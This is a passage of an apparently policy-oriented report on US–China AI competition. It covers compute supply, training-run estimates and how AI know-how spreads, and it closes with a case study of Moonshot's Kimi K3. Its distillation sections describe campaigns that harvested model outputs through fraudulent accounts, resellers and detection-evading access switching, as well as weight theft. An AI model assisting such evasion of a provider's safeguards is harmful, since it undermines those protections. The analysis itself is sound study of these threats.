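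Epoch AI projects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million in 2030. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years then.

In the following years, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. By 2031 Huawei hopes to fit as many transistors into a given area as a 1.4-nanometer factory could, without the machines such a factory needs. Stacking probably won't close the gap quickly, because Nvidia is expected to start stacking its own, denser circuits in 2028, and two layers of a large AI chip are much harder to cool than two layers of a phone chip.

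Beijing wants to move faster. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft program that would use 80% domestic chips and finish around 2028. A lack of buildings is unlikely to limit the program, since *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, compared with about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Chips are harder to find, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't satisfy customers at home.

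Chinese chips have a mixed record in training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. But Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascends. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, has reported training a large model on Chinese chips too. Meituan's report is probably better evidence that outsiders can use these chips, because Huawei has the engineers who designed them and an interest in selling them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also describes Chinese chips as beginning to power training runs, after first being used to run finished models.

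### Enough for a training run

The amount of compute a frontier training run takes depends heavily on its date. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, equivalent to about 1,160 H100s running for 100 days. ChinaTalk multiplied this figure by 1.5 because it suspects that Chinese developers understate their compute use, but even the adjusted figure is tiny by American standards.

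Researchers commonly put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a run achieves 30% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 0.30 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 8.4 million seconds,

or about 97 days. Developers don't disclose the size of their latest runs. But if training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate McGuire reported, a leading run in November 2026 would be 6.8 times as large and take about 680,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. The table compares the three runs, each spread over 100 days, with ChinaTalk's median for each route.

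| Route | DeepSeek V3, late 2024 (1,160 H100-equivalents) | Grok 4, mid-2025 (100,000) | Extrapolated run, late 2026 (680,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 0.3% | 22% | 148% |
| Smuggled | 0.3% | 22% | 150% |
| Made in China | 0.1% | 11% | 75% |
| Rented abroad | 0.1% | 10% | 66% |
| All four | 0.04% | 3.5% | 24% |

Each of the four routes could supply enough total computing power for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but a developer needs most of the chips in one place, which rules out much of that total. Almost half of the legally bought computing power consists of H20s, and a developer would have to connect about 670,000 of them to match 100,000 H100s. Smuggled chips often arrive in small lots.

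Domestic chips provide more computing power than might be expected. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in operation, nearly all of it from Ascend 910Cs. They found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Horinger could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about 120 days if the Ascends worked as efficiently as H100s, or a little over 160 with the shortfall that DeepSeek found. Both figures assume that Huawei gave the whole site to one developer and solved the software problems that DeepSeek couldn't. Such a run is therefore far from certain, but a lack of computing power alone wouldn't prevent it.

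The late-2026 run would take Horinger more than two years. The DayOne campus in Johor, with 584,000 H100-equivalents, could do it in about 116 days, but there is no public figure for how much of that campus Chinese companies use. Premise 3 therefore looks sound for a model of mid-2025 scale. For the largest runs of late 2026, it probably depends on renting, and on one tenant getting nearly all of a very large site.

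China's domestically made chips could eventually be enough to reach a fixed threshold, even without rented or smuggled ones. The late-2026 run would need less than 6% of the computing power Huawei would produce in 2030 under Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. American developers would have passed that threshold by then, but they lose exclusivity once a follower reaches it.

### Enough for experiments

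A final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Developers first test designs and data on smaller models, and many of those tests fail. Suppose this work uses three times as much compute as the final run. A developer that makes one model a year on the scale of Grok 4 would then need about 110,000 H100-equivalents running all year. Five such developers would need 550,000, roughly a fifth of ChinaTalk's total for all of China.

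At the scale of late 2026, the same five developers would need 3.7 million. That is more than ChinaTalk's total and about 80% of the 4.6 million in the Institute for Progress's October estimate, which would leave almost nothing for serving users. The routes could probably support one or two developers experimenting at that scale if the others gave up chips for them. Because the companies compete, they would probably need pressure from Beijing to do so.

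ChinaTalk's demand estimate suggests that Chinese developers were working on a much smaller scale. It put all training in China at about 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year, with an allowance of roughly 50 million for research beyond production runs. Grok 4's final run alone took about 240 million hours, by the calculation above. ChinaTalk extrapolated its figure from DeepSeek V3, so it could easily be several times too low. But Feith noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at roughly 16 to 1.

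A shortage of experiments wouldn't necessarily stop a follower, which can learn from what the leader has already tried. It would be a more serious problem for a country trying to overtake the leader, because nobody else would have done the experiments first.

### Enough for users and agents

Chatbots need surprisingly little compute. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 345 million monthly users in September, according to Everlyn and colleagues. ChinaTalk assumes that an H100-equivalent can process about 800,000 tokens an hour and that a casual user needs about 1,000 tokens a day. If every one of Doubao's monthly users used it that much daily, they would keep only about 18,000 H100-equivalents busy. (ChinaTalk gives just 1,000 for a casual population of similar size, which would be right only if a much smaller model served them.)

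AI agents use far more, because they can work without waiting for a person to type. An agent that processes 50 tokens a second gets through 180,000 an hour, so one H100-equivalent could run four or five of them. Real agents could easily use several times more or fewer tokens, and larger models are slower. With these assumptions, the different uses compare as follows:

| Use | H100-equivalent hours a year | Share of 2.8 million chips running nonstop |
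|---|---|---|
| 345 million chatbot users | 160 million | 0.6% |
| One final run the size of Grok 4's | 240 million | 1% |
| One final run at the late-2026 scale | 1.6 billion | 7% |
| One million agents working around the clock | 2 billion | 8% |
| Ten million agents working around the clock | 20 billion | 80% |

Ten million agents would use about 12 times as much compute in a year as the largest of these training runs. Because no fleet runs nonstop, they would need 4.1 million H100-equivalents at 55% utilization, which is more than ChinaTalk's total count. China could run a million agents without much difficulty, but ten million would take nearly all the compute it had in October 2026.

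H100-equivalents probably understate China's capacity to run AI models, because they don't account for memory speed. The H20 moves data about 20% faster than the H100, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally could produce as much text as 1.8 million H100s, eight times their total in H100-equivalents. They might be enough to run several million more agents, as long as the models fit the chips well.

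The United States would still be able to run many more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's own chips alone at almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Demand is also growing faster than Chinese supply. ChinaTalk estimated that global token use was growing about fivefold a year, and that China would need around 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 to keep up. The 11 million figure relies on the doubtful 20% in ChinaTalk's demand estimate, but the Institute for Progress doesn't expect China to reach even 9 million until 2027.

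## How the know-how spreads

Chips are of little use to a developer that doesn't know how to train models on them. A developer has to design the model, choose and clean the data, and notice when a training run on tens of thousands of chips is going wrong. Premise 4 is that this know-how also crosses borders, through published research, open-weight models, people who change jobs, distillation and theft. Each channel works to some extent, but they spread different kinds of know-how. Distillation, which caused the most alarm in 2026, works only while the leader lets customers use its best models.

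### Papers and people

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and competent outsiders could build one from the paper. American developers have since grown more secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and hardware. Papers also tend to omit failed experiments, and knowing what not to try can save a follower a lot of compute.

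A leading developer that keeps its methods secret still shows others what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but did not publish how it trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. US agencies allege that DeepSeek also learned from American models' outputs, but o1 had already shown that the approach was worth investing in.

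American researchers may no longer be the main source of published work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2025, 41% of them worked in China and 34% in the United States. A sample from one conference can't show who does the most important work, but it suggests that Chinese developers would still have plenty of published research to use if American researchers stopped publishing.

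Researchers who change jobs take with them much of what papers leave out. In 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead its basic AI research, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. A new hire can tell colleagues on the first day which approaches failed, but can't bring the old employer's cluster, data or team, and what the hire knows goes out of date quickly. Still, one person probably knows a larger share of an AI project than of a fighter jet program with thousands of engineers. DeepSeek's report on V3, for example, lists roughly 200 authors.

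### Open-weight models

When a developer releases a finished model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model the same day, adapt it or keep training it. But the developer can still withhold the data and the history of failed attempts, a distinction the Stanford computer scientist James Landay draws in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The recipient may therefore have an excellent model without knowing how to make its successor.

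Open-weight models give Chinese developers little access to the American frontier. Meta popularized open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and OpenAI and Google now offer some of their own, but they keep their most capable models private. Chinese companies have been more willing to publish their best work. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, one of the strongest models then available, and planned to publish its weights within ten days.

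If a follower reaches AGI and publishes the weights, the leader's monopoly ends in every country with enough chips to run the model, including countries that could not have trained it. US chip controls may make publication more likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Chinese developers short of compute can reach more users by letting other companies run their models.

### What a student model learns

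In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own weaker model, called the student, to produce similar ones. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights and may have a completely different design. Each example it trains on shifts its own weights toward giving the teacher's answer.

Worked examples are valuable because a weak model rarely finds a good solution by itself. Suppose it solves one kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. Training by trial and error would then need about 1,000 attempts for each success it could reward. If studying the teacher's solutions first raised the success rate to one in ten, the developer could continue by trial and error with about ten attempts per success, at a hundredth of the cost. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs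 bite* (2026) said the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Know-how can also spread quickly and on a small scale. In November 2024, about two months after o1's preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba. Smaller institutions can do this too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers training Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

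A student model learns more from its teacher's reasoning than from its final answers. Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of its Claude models and another on summaries of that reasoning. The student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The second student still did well, so hiding the full reasoning reduces how much a follower learns but does not stop it from learning.

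Distillation helps a follower much more than a developer trying to overtake the leader, because there is no model better than the leader's to collect answers from. On problems that no model can solve, the follower has to pay for its own experiments. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

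The limit isn't absolute. A student model can learn coding from one teacher and mathematics from another, and might end up with a better combination of skills than either. A developer can also use the compute it saves for original research. But if the American advantage in training compute is about 16 to 1, as the Institute for Progress estimates, those savings would have to be enormous to put a Chinese developer ahead.

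### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic first published detailed numbers in February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

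The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) were much larger. The observation periods differ, so daily averages give a fairer comparison than totals:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
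| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's traffic over those two weeks was about 80 times its total in the February account, although Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it. Not every exchange became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

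Other American companies have reported similar activity. OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that R1 showed reasoning patterns and phrasing consistent with OpenAI's models. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, but did not think such attacks came only from China. Only the American companies can see the traffic behind these claims, and they have a commercial interest in stopping it. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls.

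If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be 151 billion tokens, under 1% of the 20 trillion in the earlier example of a training run. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, the share would be less than 8%. The harvested text would therefore supplement a base model that Alibaba had to train in the usual way, with a large number of chips. Distillation can make premise 3 less demanding, but it can't replace it.

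On September 8, 2026, a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies alleged that the Chinese government probably knew. They also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's list of seven companies omits StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime.

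The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired by distillation. This is a reasonable objection to using the figure, which covers V3's final training run, as a measure of what a frontier model costs.

But some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They wrote that DeepSeek used several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those two American models came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, but then the dates they gave are wrong.

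### Resellers and false accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. This resembles BIS's headquarters requirement for chips, except that a company sets the rule. As with chips, intermediaries serve the customers the rule excludes. A reseller opens accounts under false identities and passes its customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic sees what looks like an ordinary customer in Singapore or Japan.

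*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market that serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as developers of rival models. The House committee found that one wholesaler supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million of usage a day. Another reseller's customers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two of China's leading universities.

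A few of the arrangements closely resemble those in the chip trade. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations from data vendors, so it didn't have to query Claude for them.

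Text is much easier than chips to gather in small lots. Someone who buys chips in many small batches still has to install them in one place, but transcripts from 5,000 accounts fit into a single file. An American company can close an account immediately, whereas a government may need months to stop a chip broker, but the company can't take back the text already collected. Indosat could switch off INF Tech's chips in Jakarta, but there is no similar way to switch off a student model that has already learned from Claude.

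So far, the restrictions on Chinese-owned customers have done little to stop them from getting access. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the company quickly moved its traffic to another group. Uren reports that resold access is priced 70% to 90% below the official rates, partly because resellers also earn money by selling their customers' conversations to Chinese developers. Some also cheat customers by substituting a weaker model. The restrictions may therefore have helped Chinese developers get more transcripts, because a Chinese programmer who could buy from Anthropic directly would not need a reseller that keeps and sells them.

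Technical defenses look more promising than bans. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's staff found an even larger improvement in their own tests, where attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

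Those figures measure how much leaves the American company, not how much a student model learns from what gets out. Anthropic found that student models improved significantly after training on fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defenses that seem effective at first fail once the developer trains the student further.

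A defense against copying can still be useful if it pushes the follower to learn from an older model. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after safeguards spoiled its attempts, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Learning from the older Claude would have put Zhipu further behind, but learning from the other company's model might not have, so one company's defenses are much less useful than defenses across the industry.

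### Main cause or one factor among several

China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations "groundless and legally unsound". A US official quoted by AsiaOne said that Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July had defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and American developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The complaint is about fraud and breach of contract on a very large scale.

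The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and considered it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, similarly gave more credit to talent, infrastructure and resources than to distillation. She compared distillation to teaching students to pass a test, which can raise scores without much real learning.

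The evidence published so far can't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI development. The three agencies inferred from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that it was the "critical core" of that development, but the number of questions a company asks doesn't show how much of its progress came from the answers. Finding out would require training the same model with and without the harvested text. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, but it compared full reasoning with summaries rather than with no harvested text.

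Some Chinese advances clearly didn't come from distillation. In 2024 DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory a model needs to process long texts, and a chatbot's answers wouldn't have revealed that design. So the two people's account is probably closer to the truth for engineering and efficiency. For reasoning and long programming tasks, which the campaigns targeted, distillation may well have been the largest factor.

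The distinction between distillation and engineering is also becoming harder to draw, because Chinese developers use American models to do research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study new model designs, and that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Some of the engineering offered as an alternative explanation to distillation may therefore have come from Claude too. If AI does more of the work of AI research, access to the leader's model will provide skilled labor as well as training examples.

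### If the leader stops publishing and selling

A leader worried about this could keep its best models for its own use and publish nothing about them. Nobody else could then distill those models or download their weights. The follower could still learn from the last model on sale, but it would soon have learned all it could from that model. Uren thinks the export controls that the US briefly imposed on two Anthropic models in 2026 would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

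Withholding a model mainly delays followers. Suppose a follower needs six months to copy a model's skills once it is on sale. If the leader uses the model privately for a year before selling it, the lag grows from six to 18 months. It doesn't grow further unless the leader extends the delay or never sells the model.

The delay would be costly. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue just by turning away distillers, whose requests amounted to trillions of tokens. A company that withheld its best model would lose the income from every customer. It would also fall behind in use if other companies sold something nearly as good. It could compromise by selling a smaller model distilled from the secret one, but the smaller model's answers would pass on some of the secret model's skills.

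Ending publication would matter less, because leading American companies already publish little about their best models, Chinese researchers publish a great deal, and people would keep changing jobs unless the government restricted them. Secrecy could even hide the fact that an advance is possible, the kind of fact that o1's release revealed in 2024. But thousands of employees would probably know about the advance, and a government that suspected a rival had AGI would have a strong reason to recruit them or steal the model.

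### Stolen weights and code

Theft is the only channel that secrecy makes more valuable. Thieves can take documents and code as well as models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The engineer had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a startup in China. Files like these can help a developer run a large cluster, but they don't contain a trained model, and the startup would still have needed the chips.

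Weights are harder to protect when more people have them. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A company that keeps its weights on a few guarded machines can protect them much better, although Brundage doubts that leading companies can yet keep out sophisticated government hackers.

A thief doesn't need many chips to run one copy of a stolen model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a stolen model of that size would fit on about 40, plus a few more for working memory. At the rate ChinaTalk assumes, 40 chips could run fewer than 200 agents, and probably far fewer with a model this large. That might be enough to search an enemy's software for security flaws, but it would add almost nothing to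 a national economy.

Even a company that owns its model can quickly run short of compute. Moonshot stopped accepting new K3 subscriptions three days after launch because demand had exceeded its capacity. A thief serving a stolen model to the public would face the same problem and could not openly hand the work to foreign cloud companies.

The thief could also use the stolen model as a teacher. It could ask unlimited questions, see all of the reasoning and train a smaller model that needed fewer chips, and nobody could stop it by closing an account. Or it could keep training the stolen weights, which would avoid most of the cost of a base model. But it wouldn't have the leader's data or the experience of having made the model, so it would fall behind as the leader released better ones unless it could steal again.

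That disadvantage would shrink if the stolen model were AGI. By definition, it could do AI research about as well as people, so the thief could use copies of it to reconstruct the missing know-how. The copies would still need chips for their experiments, and a thief with a few thousand chips could test far fewer ideas than a leader with millions.

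## Kimi K3 as a test of the argument

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup founded three years earlier, released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. It is a useful test of premises 1 to 4, because rented chips, smuggled chips, intermediaries and distillation all appear in accounts of how Moonshot made it. The accounts conflict, and several rest on anonymous sources. By one estimate, K3's main training run used only a few thousand chips. If that is right, Moonshot could probably have made K3 even if any one of the disputed routes had been closed.

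### How close K3 came to the best American models

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. The company's announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), conceded that it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, includes results from two outside evaluators, Artificial Analysis (the first three rows below) and Vals AI (the last two):

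| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks (Elo rating) | 1,686 | 1,747 | 1,736 | 1,593 |
| AA-Briefcase, office work by agents (Elo rating) | 1,548 | 1,583 | 1,495 | 1,354 |
| SciCode, scientific programming (%) | 58.7 | 60.2 | 56.1 | 53.5 |
| Finance Agent v2 (%) | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| Legal Research Bench (%) | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 43.8 |

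K3 scored below Fable and above Opus 4.8 on all five. The gaps are mostly small. On the usual Elo scale, Fable's 61-point advantage in professional tasks means judges would prefer its work about 59% of the time. K3 beat Fable on a few outside tests, including one on banking. Some of Moonshot's own comparisons are less convincing. K3 beat Fable 42 to 35 on a test of long programming jobs, but Fable's safeguards triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

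K3 did much worse at hacking. The American and British governments' AI testing institutes gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to TechInformed, K3 never reached the final stage, running code of its choice, while the best models in the comparison did so on 20 tasks on average. NIST, the American institute's parent agency, warned that its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than those for other models because it relied on this benchmark alone. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private evaluator Irregular, was somewhat more favorable. It found that K3 reached a level on long hacking tasks that closed models had first reached in early 2026, but was less reliable than the best of them.

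So K3 was near the frontier but behind it. It still arrived sooner than many people expected. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who thought a Chinese model this good was another six months away.

### Moonshot's explanation

Moonshot attributes K3 mostly to better design. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," its president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in the year (Fortune, 2026).

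K3 contains 896 small networks, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each token. It therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to process a token. Using all of them would take about 27 times as much arithmetic.

K3 also processes long texts with less computation. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. About three-quarters of K3's layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so their work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The remaining layers still use every earlier token, because a summary loses detail. Moonshot says that these changes, along with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor K2, which would mean it needs about 40% of the compute to get the same result.

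Some of this know-how came from published research. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces several parts of the design to DeepSeek's papers, including the method of compressing what the model remembers. This supports premise 4, but the knowledge passed from one Chinese company to another, so Moonshot would have had access to it whatever American companies did.

The announcement doesn't name the chips that trained K3. One small clue is that, in the launch-day version, Moonshot AI reported testing the model's programming on Nvidia H200s. A later version says only "Hopper GPUs", which could also mean the older H800s.

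### Which chips Moonshot used

On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". He thought Moonshot had "likely" used them for training but published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Acquiring the servers differs legally from accessing GB300s in Thailand, because renting the chips there from a non-Chinese owner was generally lawful at the time.

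Bloomberg reported instead, according to The Next Web, that Moonshot had trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Several sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied they were H200s but declined to say what kind they were, and it did not deny supplying 20,000 chips. The chips' location is also unclear, because Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent foreign-owned chips abroad and lease them to customers in China. A person familiar with Moonshot also told Bloomberg that the company had a way of getting Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but didn't say whether it bought or rented them.

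The Information's sources said two Chinese firms had the Blackwells in their own data centers inside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot reportedly had to link eight-chip servers at different sites, which is a slow and awkward way to train.

The best evidence on the chips comes from K3's weights. Software generates a model's random starting weights from a number called a seed, and the chip's processor cores share the work, so the pattern depends partly on how many cores the chip has. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of the pattern. On November 12, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported searching about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for matches to these traces.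 The traces in K3 matched the pattern produced by a chip with 152 cores, which means a Blackwell GB200 or GB300, and a test on physical Blackwells confirmed the match. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

Moonshot therefore very likely created K3's starting weights on Blackwells. The analysis can't show where those chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. It also can't prove that the rest of the training took place on the same chips, although developers have little reason to switch to another kind of chip during a large run.

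The match fits the White House's claim better than The Information's. Nvidia's eight-chip Blackwell servers normally contain B200s or B300s, which have 148 cores, while GB300s usually come in racks of 72. But Unemployment Labs found the 148-core pattern in a small part of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, so the company had probably used both kinds. Some of the work on K3 may well have taken place on eight-chip servers in China.

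Bloomberg's report could be right as well. Unemployment Labs estimates that K3's training took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, with a wider range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips. The estimate is based on the text K3 was trained on and doesn't appear to include the later training by trial and error. Moonshot did a lot of this later training, and created 51.2 million temporary virtual computers for K3's training and testing. Perhaps Moonshot built the base model on Blackwells and used Alibaba's chips for the later work. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain why different sources named different chips.

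### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable through an internal platform that switched access methods to avoid detection. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation about Fable in September. China's government rejected the accusation and said the country's AI progress was its own, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

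Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15. If the accusation were true, Xian joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted the reply and reported that several researchers had criticized the lack of evidence. Some also objected that nobody holds a copyright in a model's outputs, but that affects whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened.

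Xian's dates show that Moonshot can't have built the base model from Fable's answers, and DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) found that Moonshot's chief executive had described much of the underlying work in a talk in March. But distillation usually comes late in training, when two weeks could be enough to improve particular skills. Moonshot may also have had more than two weeks. Gordon reports that US officials briefly disrupted some foreign users' access to Fable in June, so some customers must have had it before July 1.

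Moonshot's technical report describes a different kind of distillation, in which the company combined the skills of nine of its own teacher models in K3. The teachers specialized in general tasks, work as an agent, and programming. This explains much of K3's late training without involving Fable, but Moonshot could still have trained the teachers partly on Claude's answers.

The Decoder argues that K3's poor hacking results support the accusation, since a model trained on Fable's answers would learn little about hacking if Fable's safeguards blocked most of the questions. That is plausible, but the results are weak evidence, because a company that gave hacking less attention would get the same ones. GLM-5.2, the leading Chinese open-weight model before K3, did even worse on the governments' test.

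Moonshot probably learned something from Claude, since Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges. No one has proven whether Moonshot learned from Fable in particular, or how much Fable contributed to K3.

### Whether closing a route would have delayed K3

Each claim points to a different control that might have stopped Moonshot:

| Claim | Status in November 2026 | Control that would have mattered |
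|---|---|---|
| Moonshot started K3 on Blackwells | Well supported by analysis of the weights | Depends on where the chips were |
| It used GB300s in Thailand | Alleged by the White House without evidence | Limits on remote access |
| It used Blackwells in Chinese data centers | Alleged by anonymous sources | Action against smuggling |
| Alibaba supplied 20,000 Nvidia chips | Reported, and not denied by Alibaba | Depends on the chips' type and location |
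| Alibaba's chips were H200s | Alleged by several sources, denied by Alibaba | Action against smuggling, or limits on remote access if the chips were abroad |
| Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers | Alleged by US officials, denied by Moonshot's employee and Beijing | Defenses against distillation |

If Alibaba's chips were H800s in China and did most of the computation, cross-border renting mattered much less than premise 1 implies. Alibaba could have bought H800s lawfully before October 2023, and no later rule could have removed them. If the chips were H200s in China, that would suggest smuggling, because very few H200s had arrived there lawfully before K3's launch.

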